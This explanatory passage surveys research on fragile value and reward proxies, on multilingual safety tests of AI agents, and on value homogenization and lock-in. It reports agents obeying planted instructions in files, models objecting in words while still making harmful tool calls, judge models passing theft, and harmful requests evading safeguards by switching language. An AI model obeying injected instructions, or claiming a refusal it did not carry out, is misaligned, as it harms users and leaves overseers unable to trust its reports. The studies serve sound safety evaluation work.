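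Yudkowsky and Soares have a second reason to avoid arguing over who gets to set a superintelligence's goals. They say the argument makes superintelligence look like a prize and could start a race to build it. That may well be true, but it concerns the effects of the debate and leaves open whether the choice of values would matter if someone solved the technical problem. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would matter. If developers could ever aim an AI, they would want it to look for what all living people would want if those people knew more and were more the people they wished to be.

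### Small differences under strong optimization

AI Impacts set out the main argument that values could matter in that case. People who agree about what is good today might want very different things if they had much more power. A utilitarian and a Christian may both work to reduce poverty. With enough power, the utilitarian might replace humanity with efficient producers of pleasure, while the Christian might devote most resources to glorifying God. Each would regard the other's future as a terrible loss. AI may give some people that power, and the result could be catastrophic by nearly everyone else's standards, even if the AI did exactly what its operator asked.

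Carlsmith reaches a similar point from Yudkowsky's own premises. Yudkowsky holds that human value is fragile, so an AI that optimized hard for a slightly wrong version of it would produce a nearly worthless future. The usual explanation is that two goals can agree in familiar situations but diverge when an agent searches a far larger set of possibilities for the best one. Carlsmith observes that this explanation isn't specific to machines. People's values also differ slightly, so by the same argument, one person's ideal future could be nearly worthless to another.

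Carlsmith doesn't endorse that conclusion. He thinks a great many people would do far better with unlimited power than an AI with an arbitrary goal, and says that those who think value is fragile need to explain why human similarities protect us from one another. AI Impacts notes that all humans might largely agree after extensive reflection, though Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended.

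Their examples are also a poor fit for cultural narrowness. Carlsmith's sharpest contrast is between classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians, who put preventing suffering first and so might prefer an empty universe. He says the two groups share thinking styles and even blogging communities. If people that similar would build such different worlds, a developer couldn't solve the problem by collecting ratings from more countries.

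Carlsmith suggests that the real danger may be concentration of power. People with different values already live together, partly because checks and balances stop any one of them from imposing their preferred future on the rest. He adds that many powerful agents aren't enough if none of them cares about people. A reader objected that the argument may prove too much, because ordinary population growth also fills the world with people who have different values, and people don't usually count that as a threat.

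#### A model of fragile value

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, work out mathematically when a slightly wrong goal leads to disaster. In their model, each possible state of the world has a value to humans, given by a function f, and a value to the agent, given by a function g. Training guarantees that g resembles f in some specified way, which makes g a "proxy" for f. The agent optimizes the world for g with power k, where a larger k concentrates more probability on the states with the highest g. One of their example optimizers follows the formula for a policy trained with a KL penalty, with states in place of actions and k in place of 1/β, so weakening the penalty corresponds to increasing the agent's power.

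They call g "η-catastrophic" if, as k grows without limit, the average human value always ends up at η or below. They call g fully catastrophic if human value falls to the lowest level any state allows.

In their railway example, an agent controls two switches as two trains approach a junction:

| Outcome | Value to humans | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
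| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0 | 1 |

The agent's values are right for three of the four outcomes. If all four start equally likely, the chance of a crash is 25 percent at k = 0. The formula gives 31 percent at k = 1, 70 percent at k = 10 and 99 percent at k = 50, while the average value to humans falls from 0.5 to less than 0.01. Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic proxy exists whenever no state is perfect for humans and training allows g to be wrong about even one state.

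In a continuous world, they find that a proxy can have any degree of accuracy short of perfection and still be catastrophic. Roughly, they add a very narrow spike to the human value function at the worst state, so the agent pursues that state above all others. The spike can be so narrow that a test would almost never find it.

Another version treats human value as a combination of attributes, such as health and friendship. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed in 2020 that, under certain conditions, any proxy that leaves out an attribute is catastrophic. Cross and colleagues consider an agent whose proxy includes every attribute but trades them off differently than humans do. This agent ends up on the frontier, the set of states where one can't have more of one attribute without less of another. But if humans value some point on the frontier at η or less, an η-catastrophic proxy exists that leads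 the agent to that point. Their example is a restaurant agent whose goals are to serve many meals and to satisfy customers. Depending on how it weighs the two, it may serve as many meals as possible and let satisfaction fall to nothing.

These theorems establish what can happen but not how likely it is, and Cross and colleagues expect most naturally arising proxies to be well aligned if training is accurate. The results also describe the limit of unlimited power, whereas developers can keep k low, for instance with a KL penalty. "Catastrophic" refers only to the states in the model, so in the restaurant example it might mean a room full of dissatisfied customers.

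#### Whether a cultural omission could be catastrophic

The model has a single human value function, so culture doesn't appear in it. We can add culture by letting f be the value to one community and g the reward from an outside scorer. The clinic case then has the same structure. With λ = 2, the reward ranks the phone call highest, while the community values it at −0.2. As k grows, the agent always makes the call, so the reward is η-catastrophic for η = −0.2. It is not fully catastrophic, because the agent still avoids the one action the community rates even lower.

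Cultural narrowness makes some errors more likely than others. A scorer from another society will often give too little weight, or none, to something that people in the scorer's society seldom think about. The errors in the attribute models are of this kind. Respondents to the Moral Machine showed a similar pattern on a larger scale, since they mostly shared the same concerns but weighted them differently. But nothing in any culture's common sense would lead a scorer to produce the narrow spike, in which the worst possible state is rated as the best, and including more cultures wouldn't rule out such a spike either.

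The harm from omitting a value depends on how that value combines with the others. Suppose an agent divides one unit of money between health, x, and keeping villagers on their ancestral land, y. Its scorer omits the villagers' attachment to the land, so the agent spends everything on health. If the villagers' value is √x + √y, the agent's plan is worth 1 to them, while an even split would have been worth about 1.41. If their value is √(x·y), the even split would have been worth 0.5 and the plan is worth nothing, because for them health can't make up for losing the land. An outsider could easily assume the first formula when the second is true.

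Every villager survives in both versions. The loss may be permanent, but most definitions of catastrophic risk wouldn't cover it. An omission could kill people if the scorer left out a custom that keeps them alive, such as a way of sharing water that looks like mere etiquette. But an agent that values survival has a reason to find out what the custom does, and a more capable agent is more likely to succeed. It has no such reason to find out about the land, because knowing wouldn't raise its reward. Greater capability can therefore help an agent with a narrow reward learn how to keep people alive, but it won't make the agent value the other things they live for.

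## Whether safeguards against agreed harms hold across languages

Nearly everyone would agree that a clinic shouldn't cancel a patient's insulin to make her come back, but that agreement protects her only if the scorer rates the cancellation as harmful. In the clinic example, the agent rejected this option, Z, because the scorer gave it a harm of 1. Suppose the agent now works in a language that hardly appeared in the scorer's safety training, and the scorer misclassifies the cancellation as routine paperwork with a harm of 0.1. With λ = 2, the reward for Z rises from 1.2 − 2·1 = −0.8 to 1.2 − 2·0.1 = 1.0. The agent now chooses Z, because its reward is higher than the reward for phoning the family (0.9) or sending a discreet text (0.7).

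More training then makes things worse for the patient. With the same base distribution, in which Z makes up 1 percent of actions, training at β = 0.05 raises Z's share to 41 percent. With the correct reading, the same training almost eliminated Z. The misreading has to be severe to have this effect, because Z overtakes the phone call only if the scorer puts Z's harm below 0.15.

### Narrow values and narrow coverage

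A reward has narrow values when the people behind it judge an act differently from the people it affects. It has narrow coverage when both groups agree about the act, but the model fails to apply their judgment in some languages or settings. Let Ĥ(a) be the harm that the scorer actually reads in action a, in the language the agent is using. The total error in the reward then has two parts:

R(a) − V_j(a) = λ·(H_j(a) − H₀(a)) + λ·(H₀(a) − Ĥ(a))

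The difference H_j − H₀ measures the error from narrow values, and H₀ − Ĥ measures the error from narrow coverage. The phone call has an error of 1.1, entirely from values, and the misread insulin cancellation has an error of 1.8, entirely from coverage.

A developer can often tell the two apart by scoring an English description of the same act. If the scorer penalizes the act in English but not in Kiswahili, the problem is coverage, and more Kiswahili examples may fix it without anyone having to decide whose values should prevail. If the scorer doesn't penalize the phone call in either language, translation won't solve the problem.

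Most research on coverage tests whether agents refuse harmful requests, not whether the rewards that trained them were sound. An agent may refuse poorly in a language because the reward covered that language badly, or because another stage of training included too few examples in it. The studies below don't separate these causes.

### The safety institutes' joint test

In 2025, government bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom jointly tested AI agents in nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. UK AISI's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, appeared in July 2025, and Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give the full results in *International Joint Testing Exercise*.

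The report doesn't name the two models that served as agents. Model A was larger and closed, and Model B was smaller, with weights that anyone can download. Each attempted 156 tasks per language, using simulated tools:

- In 93 tasks, the user openly asked for fraud or the misuse of private information. The agent passed if it refused.
- In 38 tasks, the request was innocent, but a file or web page contained a planted instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent passed if the planted instruction had no effect.
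- In 25 tasks, the request was innocent but needed care, such as posting a batch of messages when one of them contained a password. The agent passed if it did the job safely or asked for clarification.

People fluent in each language graded the results. Model A passed between 33 and 57 percent of tasks, depending on the language, averaging 46 percent. Model B passed between 14 and 35 percent, averaging 23 percent. For the two models combined, the pass rate was about 40 percent in English and roughly 35 percent across all nine languages.

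English was only slightly ahead, and not for every model or type of task. Model B passed 35 percent of tasks in French but only 24 percent in English. The samples were small, and each model ran only once in each language. With 156 tasks, a pass rate near 50 percent has a margin of error of about 8 points either way.

The openly malicious requests bear most directly on harms that people agree about. For four languages, the report's appendices give enough detail to compare how often the agents refused them:

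| Language | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 49% | 33% |
| Japanese | 44% | 27% |
| Hindi | 41% | 31% |
| Kiswahili | 33% | 13% |

Scores in this table are highest in English and much lower in Kiswahili, though Model B did better on such requests in French than in English. In Kiswahili, Model A sometimes agreed to share patients' records for "research purposes" without checking who would receive them. Different people graded different languages, so some of the gaps between languages may come from differences in grading.

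A high pass rate doesn't always mean an agent is safe. Canada's institute, which handled Farsi, found that the agents resisted planted instructions better in Farsi than in English. The institute suspects the agents were worse at following instructions in Farsi, since they often completed a harmful task in English but managed only part of it in Farsi. It expects the models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language.

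Pass rates differed much more between agents and chat models than between languages. In an earlier exercise by the same network, which tested conversation, the highest pass rates were about 99 percent. The agents' best pass rates, for a few combinations of model and risk, were 60 to 70 percent, lower than the weakest category in the earlier exercise. Seah and colleagues caution that the two exercises used different models and topics. The agents also had few safeguards, and in tasks that needed care, an agent failed if it couldn't use the tools. These differences could account for some of the gap, but a developer who has tested only chat still has little reason to expect an agent to be as safe.

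#### Whether judge models noticed

Two more models, C and D, graded the same attempts. Depending on the language, Model C's pass-or-fail verdicts disagreed with the human ones in 15 to 36 percent of cases, and Model D's in 23 to 41 percent. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

The judge models were usually more lenient than people, although both were stricter in Mandarin. When a user asked an agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, the judges classed the request as innocent. They also passed some agents that began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, which people counted as partial compliance.

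This evidence comes closest to the misread insulin cancellation, because a developer can use a judge model's verdicts as a reward. If the judge model mistook theft for an ordinary transfer, that reward would train agents to steal. UK AISI concludes that judge models can't yet reliably replace people in assessing what agents do. However, the institutes didn't train any agent on the verdicts, and Model D's developer claimed support only for English.

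### Refusing in words and refusing in action

Two studies from October 2026 looked more closely at how agents respond to harmful requests. For *Lumen-bench*, Bonás, Laitz and colleagues (2026) wrote 108 short workplace requests in Portuguese that they considered clearly wrong. Examples include leaking an employee's medical records and setting a recruitment filter to show only men. Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated the requests into English, Spanish, Mandarin and Hindi, but bilingual people did not systematically check the translations.

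The researchers gave each request to thirty models, along with 21 ordinary office tools that were harmless in themselves. They varied the social pressure in the request, for instance by mentioning a superior or a deadline. They also varied the instructions, which either told the model to refuse unethical requests or were neutral. There were 194,400 trials in total. A judge model classified whether the tool calls carried out the harm, and its verdicts matched one researcher's in 89 percent of 83 Portuguese cases.

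Comparing each model with itself across languages keeps a few bad models from dominating the result. Under the ethical instructions, 14 of the 30 models took harmful actions more often in Hindi than in English, 4 did so less often and 12 were tied. Portuguese was similar. Spanish and Mandarin showed no reliable difference from English. Under the neutral instructions, the models did worse in Spanish and Hindi than in English, though the Hindi result was weaker when limited to scenarios with complete data.

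The gap was large for some models. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model released in 2024, carried out 1.2 percent of the harmful requests in English and 40.2 percent in Hindi. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 made no substantive tool calls in response to harmful requests in any language. Gemini completed all 110 legitimate requests in a separate check, so its result wasn't due to an inability to use the tools. Safeguards can therefore hold across languages, at least for plain requests in five widely spoken languages.

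Replacing the ethical instructions with neutral ones also raised the overall rate of harmful action, from 2.8 to 13.6 percent. A business that leaves out a few sentences of ethical instructions when it sets up an agent may lose more protection than it would by switching to another language.

Bonás and colleagues also found that in 8.6 percent of the cases with a substantive tool call, the model refused or objected in words but made the harmful call anyway. When they later applied the calls to a simulated company, 69 percent of these contradictory calls changed something, such as a record or a file. A reward based only on the model's words would count these cases as refusals.

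Some of the scenarios may test values as well as whether safeguards work in each language. Societies differ in how firmly they condemn hiring only men, so a model that complies in Hindi may have failed to recognize the harm, or it may have learned a milder view of it from Hindi text. The researchers didn't check whether people in different countries agreed with their labels.

#### Harmless because it didn't understand

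*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) divides an agent's response to a harmful request into two decisions. The agent first decides whether to open a web page that would help with the request (tool admission). If it opens the page, it then decides what to tell the user. The researchers put 296 harmful requests to ten models in English, Chinese, Hindi, Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole.

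On average, the models opened the page for 46.9 percent of the harmful requests in English and 67.4 percent in the other languages. The average rose for every model. The researchers also gave eight of the models innocent requests, to check whether they were just opening more pages in general. The four closed models opened the page for about 95 percent of the innocent requests in both English and Igbo. But they were worse at telling harmful requests from innocent ones in Igbo, where they opened the page for 73 percent of the harmful requests, compared with 39 percent in English.

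Opening a page does no harm by itself. But the share of requests that led the closed models to both open a page and give a harmful answer also rose, from 17.7 percent in English to between 28.2 and 55.3 percent in the other languages. The language of the request mattered much more than the language of the page. Translating only the page produced no consistent increase in harm.

The four smallest models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, seemed to contradict this. After opening a page, they gave harmful answers 64 percent of the time in English but only 53 percent of the time across Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. To find out why, Nawal and colleagues used another model to sort the harmless answers into refusals and failures:

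| Language of request | Small models: refusal / failure | Closed models: refusal / failure |
|---|---|---|
| English | 70% / 24% | 91% / 6% |
| Hindi | 48% / 50% | 92% / 5% |
| Igbo | 27% / 71% | 66% / 28% |
| Lao | 23% / 71% | 88% / 8% |

An answer counted as a failure if it misunderstood the task, made no sense or was too generic to use. The remaining answers, which are not in the table, looked harmful on this second check. So in Igbo and Lao, most of the small models' harmless answers were harmless because the models couldn't do what the user wanted. In a separate test, the small models could state the aim of 99 percent of the English requests, but only 10 to 48 percent of those in the four less-served languages. When the researchers excluded requests for copyrighted text, the small models' rate of harmful answers in these languages was about the same as in English for requests they understood,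 and lower for requests they didn't.

This helps explain why a more capable model can appear less safe. A model that can't understand a request in Lao can't help with it, so it may look safe until it learns more Lao. If its refusals don't improve too, the harm will grow. The closed models understood far more, and their harmless answers were mostly refusals, but they also gave harmful answers more often outside English.

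The evidence is weaker for the languages where the effect matters most. Native speakers checked the harm ratings in English, Chinese and Hindi, but not in the other four, and no human checked how the harmless answers were sorted. The closed models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, were also well behind the frontier by October 2026.

### Recognizing a harm without refusing it

A model may answer a harmful request because it doesn't detect the harm, or because it detects the harm but doesn't refuse. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) looked inside three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to see which was happening. The models refused 87.9 percent of harmful requests in ten languages that are common on the web, such as English and Japanese, but only 43.9 percent in six that are rare there, including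 Amharic, Khmer and Yoruba.

When a language model reads a request x, it produces a long list of internal numbers, h(x). The researchers averaged these numbers over harmful requests in the common languages and again over harmless ones, and took the difference as a direction v. The harmfulness score of any request is then

s(x) = h(x) · v,

which is higher the further the request lies in the harmful direction. In most of the rare languages, a randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85 percent of the time. This was so even in languages where the models seldom refused.

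However, harmful requests in the rare languages scored lower overall. Suppose a model refuses anything that scores above 5. In English, harmful requests might score around 8 and harmless ones around 2. If the scores in Khmer are around 4 and −1, the model still separates them but refuses neither. Raising the score inside the model made it refuse more, which suggests that the low scores were part of the reason it failed to refuse.

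Aziz and colleagues then built a correction that uses 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each rare language to decide when to strengthen the signal. It raised refusals of harmful requests to 67.2 percent, recovering about half of the lost protection, while refusals of harmless requests stayed fairly low, at 12.7 percent. In most of the remaining failures for one of the models, Qwen, the correction had identified the request as harmful but the model answered anyway.

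These results seem to conflict with the finding that small models often couldn't say what a request in Igbo or Lao was asking for. The two studies tested mostly different rare languages, but both included Llama-3.1-8B, so a difference in models can't fully explain the conflict. Both findings could be true of the same model, because recognizing a few alarming words may be enough to raise a harmfulness score even when the model doesn't understand the request. If so, the score might work less well for an act like cancelling insulin, which sounds harmless and is dangerous only in context.

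A direction learned from one group of languages still worked in another, which is the important result for the dispute over values. The models didn't need a separate Khmer concept of harm to recognize most of these requests. Where that is true, better coverage is a technical repair that doesn't require settling a moral disagreement.

### A safety instruction that seemed to backfire

In March, Fukui (2026) claimed in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* that an instruction can improve behaviour in one language and worsen it in another. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, simulated groups of ten agents living in a residential facility under an authority figure whose demands became increasingly coercive. Some agents were instructed to refuse harmful demands and protect vulnerable people. As the share of these agents grew, an index of "collective pathology" fell sharply in English but rose in Japanese. Fukui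 calls this reversal "alignment backfire".

The index is a questionable measure of harm. It counts keywords and other markers in the agents' messages and combines three standardized rates:

index = private thoughts + sexual content − protective speech

Suppose that, after the instruction, a group's private thoughts rise by 1.5 units, its sexual content falls by 0.3 and its protective speech rises by 0.5. The index rises by 1.5 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.7, which counts as more pathology even though the agents produce less sexual content and speak up for one another more. Fukui treats private thoughts as a sign of withdrawal, as they might be in group therapy, but an agent may also be using them to work out how to object.

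The paper is also inconsistent about the instruction's language, since one passage says every agent received it in English and another lists it among the translated materials. If the Japanese-speaking agents read an English instruction, the mixture of languages could have affected the result. A larger experiment found the expected improvement in eight of 16 languages, but the effect was reversed in some of the other eight and absent in the rest. When Fukui repeated the comparison with three model families, the improvement in English appeared in all of them, while the reversal in Japanese depended on the model.

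One simulated scenario with a disputed index can't establish that safety instructions do harm in Japanese. But it gives developers a reason to check whether a safety instruction helps or does harm in each language, rather than assume that at worst it will be less effective.

### Weapons, cyberattacks and the weakest language

A safeguard that works poorly in Hausa fails Hausa speakers first, which looks like unequal service. The gap can also be a safety problem for people who never use Hausa. Safeguards against weapons and cyberattacks exist to protect everyone, but they are only as effective as they are in their weakest language, because a person who means harm can switch to that language and their victims may live anywhere.

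AI developers have begun to accept this argument. In July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published a brief titled *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). The brief points out that malicious users don't all work in English and that a model may behave differently in other languages. Relevant technical knowledge also exists in many languages, so testing only in English may underestimate what a model can help someone do.

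The Frontier Model Forum treats culture as a separate source of weakness, though its main example concerns local circumstances more than values. An answer that seems low-risk elsewhere could give an attacker real help in a country with poor controls on access to biological materials, even though people in both places oppose the attack. A scorer would need to know about local controls to recognize the danger, just as the clinic's scorer needed to know what a phone call could lead to.

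The Forum acknowledges that "more work remains to be done" on how cultural weaknesses affect these risks. As an example of cultural blind spots, it cites a Singapore-led exercise in which more than 350 participants from nine Asian countries drew over 1,000 stereotypes from language models. This is evidence that the models are biased, but not that they would help someone with a weapon. The joint test covered fraud and leaks, and *Lumen-bench* covered workplace wrongdoing, so any link to catastrophe is still largely inferred. Filters outside the model might also catch what it fails to refuse, although the Forum says it isn't yet clear whether the known failures come from the models, the filters or both.

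People doing this work in Nigeria make a broader argument that it is safety work. Most of the raters, texts and ethical theories behind the models are Western, so a model may be systematically wrong about mental distress or proper behaviour among speakers of Yoruba, Hausa or Nigerian Pidgin. On this view, such a model is misaligned as well as inaccurate. The argument is also about institutions, because catastrophe might come from a slow loss of human oversight, which is more likely where regulators are weak and few officials have encountered the idea of AI risk. Advanced systems are already reaching such countries, whose governments often lack the technical staff to influence international standards.

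The example of mental distress involves both coverage and values. A model that fails to notice that someone writing in Yoruba is planning suicide has a gap in coverage, since people in any culture would want it to notice. If it treats ordinary grief as an illness, the problem may be whose idea of illness it learned. The argument about institutions doesn't depend on rewards, because an agent with excellent judgment in Hausa would still need people nearby who could check its work and stop it.

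## How one set of values could spread through many agents

People judge an agent's work by their own sense of what is acceptable. That check is weaker if most agents share a blind spot, and weaker still if the agents have changed what people accept.

The worry is a feedback loop. A few language models supply the rewards for many agents. Those agents give advice, make bookings and write in the ways their rewards favour, which influences what people choose and read. Some of the resulting text and ratings are then used to train the next models, which score the next agents. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) describes the part of the loop that runs through users. Models favour common patterns, users pick them up, and later models are trained on what those users write.

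Discussions of this loop often run three harms together:

- Correlated failure: many systems make the same mistake at once because they share a model. This is the most direct danger of a monoculture.
- Loss of diversity: people or agents come to act, write or think more alike.
- Value lock-in: one set of values becomes so entrenched that later correction is very hard.

Any one of these can happen without the others. A thousand identical agents could all fail one day and work again the next, without changing anyone's values. A society could also lose much of its variety and later recover it.

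### From one reward to many agents

Some evidence suggests that rewards come from few sources. All the reward models in Christian and colleagues' main test were built on Llama or Gemma, though the two families lean in different directions. GPT-4's judgments shaped most of the chat models that Ryan and colleagues studied.

We can use the formula for a policy trained with a KL penalty to calculate the effect of a shared reward. Suppose two developers start with base models that reflect communities with opposite customs, so that one model chooses A over B 90 percent of the time and the other 10 percent. Both developers then train their models with a reward that scores A 0.3 higher than B.

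| Training | Share of A, first agent | Share of A, second agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 10% | 80 points |
| β = 0.1 | 99% | 69% | 30 points |
| β = 0.05 | over 99% | 98% | 2 points |

The shared reward nearly erases a difference that the two base models had preserved. Developers want this when A is refusing to help a poisoner, but it is less welcome when A is a way of addressing elders.

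### When errors coincide

Suppose a town has five clinics, each with an agent that decides who needs urgent care. A patient describes a heart attack in a local idiom, and each agent has a 10 percent chance of taking it for sadness. If their errors are independent, all five will turn the patient away in one case in 100,000. If they share a scorer and always err together, all five will do so in one case in ten. The average number of mistakes is the same, but when the agents err together, a patient who is wrongly turned away by one clinic can't get help by trying another.

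Shared errors also help anyone who wants to exploit them. If adding "in keeping with local custom" to a message fools one scorer, it may work on every agent trained with that scorer.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that a shared system may not lead to better decisions, even in normal times. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. A firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm's ranking, which is more accurate but identical for every firm that uses it. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available.

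Take three candidates worth 3, 2 and 1 to either firm. A firm's own ranking puts the best candidate first 57 percent of the time, while the algorithm does so 60 percent of the time. Under the Mallows model, one of the patterns of error that Kleinberg and Raghavan study, the results are:

| Rankings | Best candidate left unhired | Total value of the two hires |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | 11.6% | 4.483 |
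| Shared | 12.4% | 4.478 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both use it, and both end up slightly worse off than if neither had. If the second firm used its own ranking, it might spot someone the first one overlooked, but with a shared ranking it repeats the first firm's mistake.

The loss here is about a tenth of one percent. Kleinberg and Raghavan give another example where it is about 4 percent. They also find a pattern of error where sharing makes no difference, and cases where it helps. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) studies a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there "seems to not pose a grave risk" to overall welfare.

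These models describe hiring and measure the average quality of decisions. The clinic example is more dangerous because one patient bears all five mistakes. The hiring model also favors human judgment by assuming that the firms' own errors are independent. Five clinics with separate scorers would gain little if all the scorers came from populations that had never heard the idiom.

### A model of changing norms

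Correlated failure can happen in a day, but lock-in would take much longer, so most work on lock-in relies on models. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind build a model from equations and simulations, without data from real users.

Everyone in the model has a personal assistant. V stands for the person's values, M for the assistant's picture of those values, and E for the values that would serve the person best in current conditions. At each step:

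- M moves a fraction m of the way towards V, as the assistant learns about its user.
- V moves a fraction a of the way towards M, because the assistant influences its user.
- V moves a fraction w of the way towards E, as the person learns from experience.
- V also moves towards the values of the person's contacts, and drifts a little at random.

Tomašev and colleagues call a "alignment strength", but it measures how much the assistant influences its user. If conditions change at a steady speed v, a single person's values trail behind them by

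v · (a + m) / (m · w).

With the model's default settings (a = 0.1, m = 0.1, w = 0.05), the lag is 40v, twice what it would be without an assistant. If the assistant learns ten times more slowly, the lag rises to 220v.

The person may not notice. In the model, people use an assistant less when its picture of them is wrong, but not when the picture is accurate and both the person and the assistant are out of date. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

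The paper also simulates sudden changes in conditions. Recovery slowed sharply when the assistant's influence was above 0.25 and its learning speed was below 0.1. In one run, strongly influenced people were still far from the new conditions at the end, and the paper describes them as trapped. But the run stopped 120 steps after the change. With the default learning speeds and that degree of influence, the equations imply that the gap takes about 128 steps to shrink by 63 percent, compared with 20 steps without an assistant. The paper proves that the effects of any temporary shock eventually fade. Much of what it calls lock-in is therefore slow recovery, and the lag lasts only if conditions keep changing.

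#### Institutions and developers

In an extension of the model, institutions follow public opinion, so E also moves towards the population's average values at a rate κ. Conditions then change at a speed of

v / (1 + (κ/w) · (1 + a/m)).

If κ equals w, society changes at half the speed of the outside pressures even without assistants. With default assistants it changes at a third of that speed, and with a = 0.5 at a seventh. People hold on to older values and institutions follow the people, so each slows the other down.

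So far, each assistant has learned only from its own user, so it preserves that person's past values and doesn't spread anyone else's. A further extension adds a fixed set of values, C, chosen by the developer. M now also moves a fraction c of the way towards C, which gives the user a lasting pull towards C of strength

k = a · c / (m + c).

Suppose two groups live in conditions that favour values of +1 and −1, and C is 0. If the groups never meet, they settle at w/(w + k) and −w/(w + k). With c = 0.1 and the other settings at their defaults, these are +0.5 and −0.5, so the groups differ by half as much as their conditions favour.

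The paper assumes a neutral C, but a culturally narrow source wouldn't be neutral. If C is +1, then under the same equations the first group stays at +1 and the second moves from −1 to 0. The effect lasts as long as the developer keeps C fixed. Of the model's cases, this one most resembles a narrow reward spreading one culture's values.

The assistants may also learn from one another's output. If they learn much faster from each other than from their users, the assistants of two people who have never met come to resemble each other more than they reflect their own users.

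How worrying this is depends on the model's assumptions that everyone uses an assistant and that nobody is born or dies, although generational change is one way norms shift. The model also treats E as the right direction for values to move. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that conditions can change for the worse, for instance if human rights protections erode, and that an attachment to older values might then be a safeguard.

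### The lock-in hypothesis and its data

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) proposes a different mechanism and tests it against real conversations. In the model, a group tries to estimate an unknown number. Each person takes noisy measurements and also consults an AI, whose answer is based on what everyone tells it. People treat that answer as independent evidence, though it partly reflects their own opinion. They become more confident, tell the AI so, and count the same evidence again.

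Let p be the AI's trust in each user, q each user's trust in the AI, and n the number of users. A trust of 1 means trusting the other's view as much as one's own. If n·p·q is greater than 1, the group is certain to settle on a false answer; otherwise, it reaches the truth. With 100 users, trust just above 0.1 in each direction is enough to cause this lock-in. Qiu, He and colleagues add that people tend to give each voice less weight as a group grows, so large numbers alone don't guarantee lock-in.

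The theorem applies to questions with a true answer, and it doesn't require a narrow reward. Double counting can entrench whatever the group believed early on. If a model began with Western assumptions, those might be more likely to become entrenched, but the theorem doesn't predict that they would.

The researchers also simulated 100 people consulting an authority on contested topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. After repeated rounds, opinions on all four topics clustered near one extreme. One small model, GPT-4.1-Nano, simulated both the people and the authority, so the result may reflect that model's behavior more than people's.

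Their real-world data came from WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and versions of ChatGPT. They extracted the concepts in users' messages, selected those most related to morality, politics or religion, and measured how varied these were. Variety fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three model version changes they could test. Among the most active 1 percent of users, all six measures of variety shifted downwards after updates, but only two of the shifts were statistically significant.

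Qiu, He and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. The data record what people typed into a chatbot, which may differ from what they believe. Someone who stops asking about religion, for example, may still be religious. The results fit a feedback loop, but they are far from showing that any value has become hard to change.

### Whether people and models are becoming more alike

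The loop could spread one set of values only if different models leaned the same way. Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, found one such tendency. They took 5,728 dilemmas from four Reddit advice forums, such as whether to move to a city or stay in a small town. GPT-4o named the main value behind each option, and the researchers grouped these values into four families. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini-2.5-Flash then each had to choose an option.

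All three models favoured exploration and growth over benevolence and connection, and connection won least often against the other values. DeepSeek is a Chinese company and the other two developers are American, so having several suppliers doesn't guarantee different values. But the models adapted somewhat, giving security more weight in women's advice than in career advice. Chen and colleagues did not compare the models' choices with people's or test whether anyone followed the advice. Forcing a model to pick one option also removes compromises it might suggest in conversation.

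Other research suggests that models do influence their users. In an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues (2023), cited by Tomašev and colleagues, writing with an opinionated model shifted people's views on policy. Alvero and colleagues (2024), cited in the review by Sourati and colleagues, found that college essays written by language models resembled those of affluent applicants and varied less within groups. The review also cites evidence that voice assistants prompt some users to soften their accents. These studies support separate parts of the loop, but a change in someone's accent or prose doesn't show that their values have changed.

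Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, tested whether similar wording means similar ideas. The study covers 61,565 programs that people submitted to 285 contests on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, between 2019 and mid-2026. Programmers often set a "seed", an arbitrary number that makes a program's random choices repeatable. Many already used 42, a joke from a Douglas Adams novel. By May 2026, 91.9 percent of the programs with a seed used it. The share had risen by about 0.3 percentage points a month before ChatGPT's release, and rose by about 1.2 points a month afterwards. (Burtch's text gives 0.92, but in the regression that figure is the increase in the monthly rate.)

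Burtch then measured similarity in two ways, by comparing the literal code and by comparing a model's representation of what the code was meant to do. After ChatGPT's release, the code became more alike, but the approaches showed no significant narrowing. Variable names and routine steps such as loading data converged most, while calls to machine-learning algorithms didn't converge.

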